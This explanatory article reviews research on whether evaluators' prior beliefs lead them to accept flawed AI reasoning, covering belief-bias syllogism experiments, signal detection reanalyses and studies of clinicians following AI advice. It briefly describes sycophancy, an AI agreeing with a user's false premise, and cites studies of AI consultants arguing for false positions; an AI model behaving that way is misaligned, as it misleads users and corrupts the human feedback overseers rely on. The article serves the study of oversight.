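# Prior beliefs and the acceptance of flawed AI reasoning

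## What does it mean for a prior belief to amplify acceptance of AI reasoning?

People who judge an AI system's output often know, or think they know, what the answer should be. Psychologists found decades ago that people are less critical of an argument when they already believe its conclusion, and researchers who study AI oversight now want to know whether this also leads people to accept flawed AI reasoning.

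Suppose someone who compares chatbot answers for a living believes, as many people do, that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. She reads an answer that supports this belief. It is right that the Earth's orbit is an ellipse, so the distance to the Sun changes over the year, and that a planet gets more heat when it is nearer its star. A second answer, equally fluent, correctly attributes the seasons to the tilt of the Earth's axis, which gives each hemisphere longer days and more direct light during the half of the year when it leans toward the Sun. The first answer's conclusion is wrong, because Australia has winter while Europe has summer, at practically the same distance from the Sun. The Earth is actually closest to the Sun in early January. She almost certainly knows about Australia's winter and may think of it while reading the first answer, or she may accept that answer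 and look for faults only in the second.

An evaluator is a person who judges an AI's output, such as a doctor deciding whether to act on a diagnosis that an AI suggests. The AI's rationale is the argument it gives for its answer. The evaluator's prior belief is what she thought about the question before seeing the output. An AI conclusion is congruent if it matches that belief and incongruent if it contradicts it.

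A rater's wrong verdict can affect more people than a doctor's wrong verdict about one patient, because AI companies train models on what raters decide. Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, and in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) that people read real users' ChatGPT prompts for the same purpose. Some evaluators are specialists. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes platforms that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI labs to teach and grade models. Ordinary users also contribute when they press a thumbs-up button or pick one of two replies.

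Raters' verdicts usually reach a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees two or more responses to the same prompt and picks the one she prefers. The company uses records of these choices, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. It then trains the assistant to produce responses that score highly. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the alternatives, and that nobody outside the labs knows how much of today's preference data comes from people and how much from other AI models. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) notes that when people do supply the data, the method depends on their ability to detect and correct a model's errors. If the rater prefers the answer about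 distance, the preference data record her choice but not the misconception behind it.

### Four terms that are easy to mix up

Confirmation bias, the broadest of the terms, is the tendency to seek, weigh and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. *What's the Difference?* (2026), drawing on a review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, describes it as a largely unintentional feature of everyday reasoning. The rater shows it if she checks the first answer by searching for "Earth elliptical orbit", which will turn up plenty of support, instead of "seasons in Australia", which would settle the question. If she ends up surer of her mistake, the result is a false confirmation, in which a wrong AI output agrees with a wrong judgment and strengthens it.

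Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is rather than by whether the conclusion follows. A rater who has the whole argument in front of her, with nothing to look up, may still accept it because she already believes the conclusion. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) brought the term into the evaluation of AI explanations in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*. They warned that crowd workers are especially prone to it, because time pressure makes people rely more on their existing beliefs and pay per task rewards speed.

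*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to assume that machine-generated solutions are correct and to pay too little attention to contrary information. This bias doesn't depend on what the AI concludes. A rater with only this bias would accept the distance answer if she saw it alone, and would accept the tilt answer just as readily. When both come from the same AI and she has to choose, belief bias gives her a reason to prefer one, but automation bias does not.

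Sycophancy is a fault in the AI, not in the evaluator. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for a model that seeks human approval in unwanted ways. Here it means agreeing with a user's stated or implied view when the AI should correct it. Suppose a user asks why July is so hot "given that we're nearest the Sun then", and the AI offers an explanation without mentioning that the premise is false. That response is sycophantic even if the person who later rates it knows about the error. Evaluators' bias toward their own beliefs can still contribute to sycophancy, because raters who reward agreement during training may teach a model to agree.

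### Whose belief, and about what?

The July question involves two beliefs about the seasons, the user's and the rater's, and studies of "bias toward the user's view" do not always distinguish between them. A rater might prefer a response that agrees with the user because it pleases the user, because it is polite, or because she shares the user's belief. Only the last is self-agreement, a preference for the response that matches the rater's own belief.

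Whether the user's belief and the rater's belief can differ depends on how a company collects its data. In author-coupled labelling, the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, so both beliefs belong to the same person. Lambert lists whether different people should do the two jobs to avoid sycophancy as an open question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman. Separating the jobs is awkward in long conversations, where someone has to pick a reply before the next turn can begin. Sharma and colleagues separated them in one test. They wrote prompts in which a user states a misconception, paired a response that agrees with one that corrects it, and gave the pairs to crowd workers who had not written the prompts. They expected this to make the feedback more reliable, and it probably does. But crowd workers hold common misconceptions too, so a rater who didn't write the prompt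 may still share the user's belief.

Another prior belief is how reliable the evaluator thinks the AI is, which can change while her beliefs about astronomy stay the same. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with AI advisers that the experimenters had told to argue for right or wrong answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the advice 67% of the time if the adviser had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, a record of being right did not make participants more likely to follow an adviser.

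This belief can also conflict with the evaluator's own view of the question. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice that differs greatly from their first judgment, but also cites work in which clinicians moved toward an algorithm's estimates despite strong initial disagreement. When the advice agrees with the evaluator's view, both beliefs favor accepting it, so an experiment that measures only one belief will attribute the effect of both to that one.

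### The two-by-two design

To test whether prior belief leads people to accept flawed reasoning, an experimenter has to vary whether the conclusion is congruent with people's prior beliefs independently of whether the reasoning is sound. The experimenter then counts how often people accept the reasoning in each of the four combinations.

The design comes from the psychology of logic. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), participants accepted 92% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 46% of those with unbelievable ones, a difference of 46 points. For invalid arguments, the acceptance rates were 92% and 8%, a difference of 84 points.

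Amplification means a pattern of this kind: congruence raises acceptance of flawed reasoning more than it raises acceptance of sound reasoning. Writing A for the acceptance rate, the claim is

A(congruent, flawed) − A(incongruent, flawed) > A(congruent, sound) − A(incongruent, sound).

If congruence raised acceptance of both sound and flawed reasoning by 20 points, the evaluator would be more lenient toward conclusions she likes, but she would still separate good arguments from bad ones as well as before. Amplification is worse because, as rearranging the inequality shows, the gap between her acceptance of sound and flawed reasoning is narrower when she agrees with the conclusion, so she discriminates least where she shares the AI's error.

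*Label Over Logic?* (2026) calls such a gap the "fallacy penalty", meaning how much higher people rate the logic of non-fallacious comments than that of fallacious ones. The penalty was 1.47 rating points in the control condition, 1.28 for comments labeled as written by an AI, and 0.42 for comments labeled as written by a human. In that study, a belief about the source shrank the penalty. The amplification claim is that agreement with the conclusion also shrinks it.

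Filling all four cells takes some care. In ordinary use, a sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, so nobody can write a sound argument that summer comes from being close to the Sun. For a rater who believes this, the cell for sound arguments with believable conclusions is empty. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by telling participants to assume the premises were true and judge only whether the conclusion followed. Another solution is to use evaluators whose beliefs are sometimes right, and to put the flaw in the reasoning without changing the conclusion. For example, an AI could correctly say that the Earth's tilt causes summer, but then explain that it does so by bringing one hemisphere nearer the Sun. The tilt brings it only a few thousand kilometres nearer, out of 150 million, which is far too little to matter. Experiments with AI explanations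 have begun to vary the logic in this way. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) tests how logically invalid explanations change people's belief in true and false news headlines.

### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

Many studies report something simpler than the four cells. *What's the Difference?* describes a typical one, in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw a mock AI recommendation. They were more likely to accept the recommendation when it matched their diagnosis. This result is unsurprising and has at least three possible explanations, only one of which is that they checked the AI's reasoning less because they welcomed its conclusion.

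People who accept AI reasoning that agrees with their prior belief may simply have kept their own answer. An evaluator who never reads the AI's output will appear to accept all congruent advice and reject all the rest. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), 22.1% of responses showed no change of belief, whatever the AI had suggested. González and colleagues found the same behaviour when they asked people to predict what a reading-comprehension model would answer. For a good model, with no explanation shown, 45% of predictions matched the model's answer and 46% matched the true one. For a bad model that followed a crude rule, 16% matched the model's answer and 48% matched the true one, so people had apparently been answering the questions themselves. The good model's results alone could have been mistaken for partial understanding of the model, because its answers were mostly the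 ones people expected.

Prior knowledge is different because it gives the evaluator a good reason to keep her answer. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed transcripts from an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a language model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On the factual questions, conversations that ended in a correct answer had fewer human turns (4.52 on average, against 5.60), and people did best when they exchanged no messages with the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest a simple strategy of answering the question if you know the answer and deferring to the model if you don't. Someone who follows it will rightly accept advice that agrees with her prior answer at a high rate, but she will do so without evaluating any reasoning.

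The remaining explanation, reduced checking, is the one that would make prior belief a problem for oversight. In this case, the evaluator would have found the flaw if she had looked, but she didn't look because she liked where the argument was going. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe one version of this in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* as "selective scrutiny", in which people examine the logic only when they find the conclusion unbelievable.

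Even a full set of four cells may not isolate it. Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19 as true or false, and then talk to an AI consultant (OpenAI's GPT-4o) that argued for a randomly assigned side. The accuracies they report translate into the share of sessions in which the judge ended on the consultant's side:

| Consultant's position | Backed the judge's first answer | Opposed it | Difference |
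|---|---|---|---|
| True | 89.6% | 74.7% | 14.9 points |
| False | 81.1% | 50.7% | 30.4 points |

The difference is about twice as large for false positions, which could reflect amplification or simply whether judges started out right. Each claim was either true or false, so judges must have started out wrong if the consultant argued for a false position they already held or a true position they rejected. Judges in the other two groups must have started out right. When the groups are averaged on this basis, judges who started out wrong ended on the consultant's side about 78% of the time, compared with about 70% for those who started out right. People who know an answer are harder to persuade otherwise, and that alone could produce the pattern, even if no one checked congruent arguments less carefully.

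The rows of this table vary the truth of the conclusion, but amplification is a claim about the quality of the reasoning. A cleaner test would hold the conclusion and the evaluator's belief fixed, change only the rationale, and ask the evaluator to judge the rationale. For example, an experimenter could show someone who knows that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons an explanation that the tilt brings one hemisphere nearer the Sun. Her knowledge justifies accepting the answer, but if she also judges the explanation correct, neither that knowledge nor loyalty to her first answer is enough to explain why. She might still not know why the tilt matters, so the experimenter also needs to check whether she catches the same mistake about distance in an argument whose conclusion she rejects.

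## Why do people check an argument less when they believe its conclusion?

Most experiments on this question use syllogisms, short arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. Syllogisms look little like the rationale an AI gives for a diagnosis, but experimenters can use logic alone to mark answers right or wrong. These experiments provide strong evidence that people accept an argument more readily when they believe its conclusion. It is harder to establish whether they also check it less, and psychologists have argued about this since 1983.

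### The syllogism experiments

For the four acceptance rates given earlier, Evans and colleagues used one valid and one invalid form of argument, and wrote each with a believable and an unbelievable conclusion. The table shows an example of each type with its rate.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. (92%) | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. (46%) |
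| Invalid | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. (92%) | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. (8%) |

The invalid argument with the believable conclusion is the closest match to flawed AI reasoning whose conclusion the evaluator agrees with. Plenty of addictive things are not cigarettes, so the conclusion is true, but the premises don't prove it. They could still be true if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette, which would make the conclusion false. Participants accepted such arguments exactly as often as valid ones with believable conclusions.

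Each of the 24 undergraduates judged one argument of each type, all on different topics. The experimenters embedded the premises in passages of about 80 words, written like current affairs articles, and asked whether the conclusion followed if everything in the passage was true. Beforehand, 32 other people had rated how believable the conclusions were on a scale from 1 to 7. The believable ones averaged about 6 and the unbelievable ones about 3, so fairly mild disbelief was enough to halve the acceptance of valid arguments.

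Evans and colleagues ran the test twice more:

| Experiment | Participants | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In all three experiments, belief made more difference to invalid arguments (84, 53 and 61 points) than to valid ones (46, 24 and 38 points). This interaction between validity and believability was significant in the first two experiments and fell just short of significance in the third (p = .067), where the experimenters had stressed that participants should say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically. A group in the second experiment that read only the premises gave much the same answers, so the long passages don't explain the result.

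### Did people skip the logic?

The simplest explanation of the interaction is selective scrutiny, which means that people examine the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. Validity should then matter a lot for unbelievable conclusions and hardly at all for believable ones. The first experiment seems to fit this perfectly, since people accepted 92% of believable conclusions whether or not the argument was valid.

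Evans and colleagues recorded some participants thinking aloud as they worked, which makes it possible to test whether disbelief makes people return to the premises. If it does, participants who began with the conclusion should have gone on to discuss the premises far more often when they found the conclusion unbelievable. They did so in 31% of cases, compared with 27% when the conclusion was believable, and this gap is much too small to explain the difference in acceptance.

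Other participants reasoned from the premises to the conclusion, so they clearly had not skipped the logic. They still sided with belief 54% of the time when the argument was invalid and its conclusion believable, compared with 30% when the argument was valid and its conclusion unbelievable. Evans and colleagues therefore moved away from selective scrutiny as an explanation, although they also thought that some of what participants said aloud was rationalization after the fact.

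*Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* offers similar evidence from reading times. It argues that people process belief and logic in parallel, notice when the two clash, and then need time to resolve the clash. A reader who accepted a believable conclusion without looking at the logic would not notice a clash.

Newstead and colleagues contrast selective scrutiny with another explanation, that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. The conclusion of the invalid cigarette argument is possible given its premises. Someone who doesn't realize that this isn't enough may think it's fine to let her beliefs decide. This would explain why belief matters most for invalid arguments, and it predicts that clearer instructions should shrink the interaction between belief and validity. The weaker result in the third experiment fits that prediction,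 though it could also be due to chance.

In the mental-models account, people also stop checking early, but at a different point. As Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, a reader imagines a situation in which the premises are true and checks whether the conclusion is also true there. If it is, and she finds it believable, she accepts the argument. If she finds it unbelievable, she looks for another situation in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false.

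With the invalid cigarette argument, she might first imagine some cheap cigarettes and a range of expensive drugs. The conclusion is true in that situation, so she stops. To find the flaw, she would have to imagine another situation, in which the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes, and she has no reason to try. Like selective scrutiny, this account predicts that people tell valid from invalid arguments better when conclusions are unbelievable. It also predicts that belief matters less for simple arguments, where the first situation people imagine is enough to get the right answer.

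### Or did they lower the bar?

Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that the interaction might not reflect reasoning ability at all. They used signal detection theory, a standard tool in research on memory and perception. In this theory, each argument feels more or less strong to the reader. Valid arguments feel stronger on average, but the two sets overlap, like two bell curves drawn on the same axis. The reader says "valid" whenever an argument feels stronger than some threshold. Her ability to discriminate is the distance between the two curves, and her willingness to say "valid" depends on where she puts the threshold. If the curves are equally wide, the distance in standard deviations is

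d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of valid arguments she accepts, F is the share of invalid ones she accepts, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve.

Suppose the curves are one standard deviation apart. A reader whose threshold is halfway between them accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If she lowers the threshold by one and a half standard deviations, she accepts 98% of valid arguments and 84% of invalid ones, a gap of 14 points. She can still tell the arguments apart as well as before, and the gap shrinks only because she now accepts nearly all of them. So even if belief only lowers the threshold, an experimenter who compares percentages can find an interaction and wrongly conclude that people reason worse about believable conclusions. The inequality that defines amplification also compares raw acceptance rates, so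 it has the same weakness.

To separate ability from willingness, Dube and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were. Each confidence level works like another threshold, so the experimenter can plot H against F at several points and draw a curve. If ability differed, believable and unbelievable arguments would fall on different curves. They fell on practically the same curve, with the believable arguments further along it.

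*The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) gives figures from one of these experiments that correspond to the acceptance rates below. The d′ values come from the formula above.

| | Valid | Invalid | Gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 86% | 61% | 25 points | 0.80 |
| Unbelievable | 68% | 32% | 36 points | 0.94 |

Rotello and Heit also describe a version with abstract problems, whose conclusions were neither believable nor unbelievable. The experimenters told one group that 85% of the conclusions were valid and another group that 15% were, when the true figure for both was 50%. Participants were right 74% of the time when the logic agreed with what they had been led to expect, and 44% of the time when it didn't. With real beliefs, the figures were 77% and 54%. People can therefore be much less accurate when logic conflicts with their expectations, even if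 the problems have no believable content.

### Which evidence decides between them?

The percentages from 1983 do not favor the signal-detection account. For the second experiment, the formula gives a d′ of about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones, so a lower threshold alone doesn't explain the results if the curves are equally wide. But each participant gave only one answer per type of argument, and pooling answers from people with different abilities and thresholds can distort d′.

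Trippas, Kellen and colleagues combined 22 studies with 993 participants in a model that allows people, arguments and studies to differ. They estimated discriminability, or how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones, at 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, with margins of error that almost completely overlapped. The evidence for practically no difference was about seven times as strong as the evidence for the alternative. On average, then, belief seems to change how willing people are to say "valid" much more than how well they reason.

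The shift in willingness could be either of two things. People might demand less of a believable argument, or they might find every argument with a believable conclusion more convincing by the same amount, whether or not it is valid. These produce nearly the same curves. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to tell them apart by showing 40 people only believable conclusions and 39 others only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if believable arguments merely felt stronger, each group would set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, and the difference between the groups would vanish.

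The difference between the groups did not vanish. The first group, which saw believable arguments, accepted 82% of valid and 58% of invalid arguments, and the second accepted 75% and 34%. A model in which both groups were equally able to tell valid from invalid arguments fitted as well as one that let this ability differ (p = .97), while a model in which both groups had the same threshold for accepting an argument fitted much worse. Stephens and colleagues concluded that people demand less of believable arguments. This conclusion assumes that people adjust their threshold to the arguments they are shown. If participants instead brought a fixed threshold from everyday life, the same difference would have appeared even if believable arguments only felt stronger.

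People also differ from this average. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues reanalyzed one large study whose participants had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one puzzle, 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days, and participants must work out how many days 5 workers need to make 5 widgets. The tempting answer is 5, but the correct answer is 100. The 111 people who solved at least one puzzle had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. The 71 who solved none scored 0.49 and 0.55, so belief made little difference to how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones.

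This is roughly what one would expect if disbelief prompts people to check an argument, but checking helps only those who are able to do it. *The SDT model of belief bias*, by Trippas, Handley and Verde, adds that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones, as the mental-models account predicts. If the pattern carries over to AI output, the evaluators who are best at finding flaws could lose the most accuracy when they agree with the conclusion. In this study, however, the more able group still did better on believable arguments than the other group.

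How the arguments are presented may also matter. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), participants saw two syllogisms side by side and had to say which was valid, so a general willingness to say "valid" couldn't determine their choice. The first two experiments found no belief bias. But when participants could see only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately. Raters who compare two chatbot responses often have both on the screen, which might reduce belief bias somewhat, but long responses are harder to take in together than two syllogisms.

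Someone who relies on an evaluator's verdict is not much better off if the evaluator lowered the threshold for accepting an argument than if they skipped the logic. In the figures from Dube and colleagues, people accepted 61% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 32% of those with unbelievable ones, whatever the reason. But the remedies would differ. Extra time or a prompt to reread helps an evaluator who hasn't looked for flaws. An evaluator who looked but let a doubtful step pass because the answer seemed right needs a stricter standard for accepting a step.

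### Studies of real arguments

Few people care whether some cigarettes are not addictive. They care more about their beliefs on politics or medicine, and arguments about these subjects usually involve evidence that a reader can criticize in many ways.

Lord, Ross and Lepper published the classic experiment, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, in 1979. They recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Every student read about two studies that the experimenters had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. They also swapped the studies' methods, so that a method that supported deterrence for half the students counted against it for the other half.

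Supporters of capital punishment rated how convincing the two studies were on a scale from −8 to 8. They gave 1.4 to the study that found deterrence and −1.8 to the other. Opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1. Since each method appeared equally often with each result, the quality of the methods can't explain the difference. Evans and colleagues saw a direct parallel to selective scrutiny, since people took welcome findings at face value and criticized the methods behind unwelcome ones. Psychologists call this pattern biased assimilation. It may not always be irrational, since a reader with good grounds for a belief may be right to doubt a study that contradicts it.

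Lord and colleagues also reported that the mixed evidence had pushed the two sides further apart, but that part of the result has held up less well. The researchers had asked students how much their attitudes had changed, rather than comparing attitudes measured before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues found in 1993 that people reported becoming more extreme, but direct measurements did not show this. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018), Guess and Coppock included a capital punishment experiment with a much larger sample and found no sign that unwelcome evidence moved people in the opposite direction. People can rate a study as unconvincing and still move a little toward its conclusion.

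The 1979 ratings don't measure how much effort people put into checking. Edwards and Smith studied that more directly in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996). They had people judge arguments about issues such as the death penalty, measured how long they took, and asked them to list the thoughts the arguments brought to mind. People spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, came up with more material to refute them, and judged them weaker. Edwards and Smith called this disconfirmation bias, and found that its size and form depended on how emotionally committed people were to the belief.

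Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing that people check an argument less when they agree with its conclusion. But someone who opposes the death penalty has probably heard and rehearsed many arguments against it, so she could list more objections to an argument in its favor without trying any harder. The longer times make this less likely to be the full explanation, but she may also take longer because she has more to recall.

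More recently, Deans-Browne and Singmann studied the kind of argument people meet on social media. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, they measured what participants believed about eight claims, then had them rate arguments that varied in how well they supported their conclusions with evidence. Ratings depended more on whether participants already believed the claim than on how good the argument was. FORRT's replication database records one successful replication, by the same research group, in its entry *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role on perceived argument quality*. Participants again preferred arguments that agreed with their beliefs, and they rated appeals to authority below inconsistent arguments.

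Amplification requires both a preference for agreeable arguments and a reduced ability to tell good arguments from bad ones when people agree with the conclusion. *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) reported different results on the second requirement from different analyses. When the researchers converted the ratings into good-or-bad verdicts and applied signal detection, people discriminated better the more strongly they believed, which is the reverse of the interaction in the syllogism experiments. They suggested that the analyses may disagree because they make different assumptions about how belief and judged quality are related. The evidence that people favor arguments they agree with therefore carries over well from syllogisms to political arguments, but the evidence that agreement makes them worse at spotting flaws has not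 so far.

### Advisers who agree

People judge the source of an argument as well as the argument. *Lay Evaluation of Financial Experts* (Zaleskiewicz, Gasiorowska and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people see human advisers as more authoritative when the advice matches an opinion they already hold. Authority was measured with six questions, each answered on a six-point scale, on qualities such as how expert, trustworthy and correct the adviser seemed.

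In the first experiment, 144 employed Polish adults read about a couple who asked a bank's adviser whether to take out a mortgage. Participants rated the adviser 2.85 on average if he advised against it, and between 3.44 and 3.69 if he recommended waiting, taking a small loan or taking a large one. People may respect advisers who recommend doing something, or participants may have assumed that a couple who visit a bank about a mortgage already want one.

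The 121 participants in the second experiment therefore said what they thought the client's opinion of the loan had been before the meeting. The adviser lost a lot of authority by advising against the loan if participants thought the client had been keen, but this advice had no detectable effect if they thought the client had been somewhat negative. This supports only half of the idea, because the adviser should also have gained authority when he agreed with a reluctant client.

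The third experiment gave clearer results. Zaleskiewicz and colleagues asked 112 people to imagine talking to an insurance agent about life insurance, and assigned each of them a positive or negative opinion of the product.

| Imagined opinion | Adviser recommends buying | Adviser recommends against buying |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3.56 | 2.99 |
| Negative | 3.06 | 3.68 |

Agreement added about 0.6 points in both directions, and neither the advice nor the opinion had an effect on its own. For comparison, 15 years of experience instead of one added about 0.4 points in the first experiment.

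However, the participants only imagined holding these opinions, and each opinion came with a reason. The positive group read that a friend had bought the insurance and found it very profitable, while the negative group read that the friend had found it very unprofitable. An adviser who agreed with the friend was therefore backed by a second source, so it was reasonable to trust that adviser somewhat more. People with real, long-held opinions might react more strongly, but they might also know enough to judge the adviser on other grounds.

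Zaleskiewicz and colleagues draw on a theory that authority acts as a "stopping mechanism", meaning that once people regard a source as authoritative, they may follow it without testing its advice or considering alternatives. If so, agreeing with an adviser could reduce checking indirectly, by making the adviser seem more expert. Their experiments measured how much authority people gave the adviser, but not whether they then checked his advice less.

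## Do people follow wrong AI advice more when it matches their first judgment?

Participants in the insurance study imagined holding an opinion, but experiments on AI advice can record people's real opinions. In most of these experiments, the participant answers a question alone, sees what the AI recommends, and then answers again or rates the recommendation. The AI gives little or no argument for its recommendation, so participants have hardly any reasoning to check.

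People accept AI advice more readily when it matches their first judgment, but most of the experiments that show this didn't establish whether the advice was wrong. The one that focused on wrong advice selected its cases in a way that could have produced its main result.

### Ratings of advice that agrees

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) ran the experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*. Mental-health professionals and students diagnosed a written case and then saw a mock AI's triage recommendation. Triage means deciding what kind of help a patient needs and how urgently. Participants rated how much they trusted the recommendation and how likely they were to accept it.

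Both ratings were higher when the recommendation matched the participant's own diagnosis. When it did not, participants who claimed more expertise were more skeptical than the rest. Bashkirova and Krpan conclude that practitioners don't simply defer to AI. They see an advantage in this, since a practitioner who resists contrary advice may catch the AI's mistakes, but that resistance also makes an AI less useful for correcting the practitioner's own biases.

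The experiment compared advice that matched participants' diagnoses with advice that didn't, but it did not compare right advice with wrong advice. The acceptance ratings may also show only that participants kept their own answers. The trust ratings are more informative, because a participant could have kept her diagnosis without trusting the AI more for agreeing. The experts' skepticism could be bias or good judgment, depending on whether they really knew more.

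*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found the same preference among street-level bureaucrats (public employees who apply rules to individual cases). The study used a realistic mock predictive policing system, and participants trusted its recommendations if these confirmed their professional judgment.

Studies of this kind have trouble measuring how agreement with the AI affects a decision. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (2025) points out that a clinician who has already made the same decision as the AI will keep it whether or not she trusts the AI, so the case can't reveal any influence. Asking for numerical estimates partly solves this problem, because advice can be close to someone's first answer without matching it exactly.

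### How much weight does agreeing advice get?

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which 28 people who work with pathology samples estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumor cells. Twenty-five were pathologists, and more than half of the group had over 15 years of experience. Laboratories need this percentage because a molecular test can come back falsely negative if the sample contains too few tumor cells. Pathologists usually judge it by eye, and their estimates vary a lot.

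Each participant first estimated 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images with help from an AI model, which gave its own percentage, marked the cells it had detected with colored dots, and showed an example of each type. The model was trained on one set of breast cancer images and did not transfer well to all the others. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made many errors on the rest, so the researchers could use its real errors as the wrong advice.

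The researchers first looked at cases in which a participant's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the participant's final estimate all erred in the same direction, and the final estimate was off by more than five percentage points. In these cases, final estimates were closer to the AI's when first estimates had been closer to it. For each point of distance between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was about 0.61 points away from the AI's.

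As Rosbach and colleagues recognized, this doesn't yet show confirmation bias. A pathologist who always moved 39% of the way from her own estimate to the AI's would produce a slope of 0.61 while treating all advice alike. If the two estimates started 10 points apart, she would end up 6.1 points from the AI's, and if they started 30 points apart, she would end up 18.3 points away. A pathologist who ignored the AI and kept her first answer would also produce a positive slope, of 1.

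To rule out these explanations, the researchers estimated how much each number contributed to the final answer:

final estimate = constant + a × first estimate + b × AI estimate.

They did this separately for congruent advice (within 15 points of the first estimate) and incongruent advice (further away). Someone who ignored the AI, or always gave it the same weight, should have the same a and b for both kinds of advice.

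| | Congruent advice (78 cases) | Incongruent advice (139 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own first estimate (a) | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on AI estimate (b) | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The reliance score measures roughly how far a participant moved toward the AI's estimate, as a share of the distance between that estimate and their own. The AI's estimate had more than twice the weight of the participant's own when the two were close, and slightly less weight when they were far apart. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that the AI had triggered confirmation bias by falsely confirming participants' first judgments, and that the difference in weights could not be explained by participants simply sticking to their first answers.

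The case selection makes this conclusion doubtful. Both groups include only cases where the participant's final estimate was wrong. In the congruent group, the AI also had to be wrong, and in the same direction as both of the participant's estimates, whereas in the incongruent group it could be right.

Suppose the true figure is 50%, a pathologist first says 80%, and the AI says 50%. The analysis drops her case if she adopts the AI's figure, because her final answer is then right, but keeps it if she stays near 80%. The incongruent group therefore excludes cases in which people followed the AI to the right answer. Now suppose she first says 70% and the AI says 65%. The analysis keeps her case whether she adopts the AI's figure or stays with her own, and drops it only if she moves close to 50%. This selection makes people look more reliant on congruent advice even if they treat all advice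 the same, so it could explain some or all of the difference in the weights.

Other features of the study add to the uncertainty. The researchers fitted the two groups in separate models, so the p-values test whether each weight differs from zero, not whether the weights differ between the groups. In the congruent group, the first estimate and the AI's were never more than 15 points apart, which makes it hard to tell which one a final answer followed. Although the two-week gap makes it less likely that participants clung to answers they remembered, people often give different numbers when they judge the same image twice, and the study had no second round without the AI to measure that variation. A fairer comparison would keep every case in which the AI was wrong, whatever the participant finally answered.

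### Does time pressure make it worse?

For half the images in each round, participants had a ten-second timer, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. Rosbach and colleagues expected this to strengthen confirmation bias, because earlier research suggested that hurried people fall back on what they already believe. But the slope from the first part of the analysis was lower with the timer (0.56) than without it (0.65). They interpreted this as weaker confirmation bias and suggested that automation bias may have taken over.

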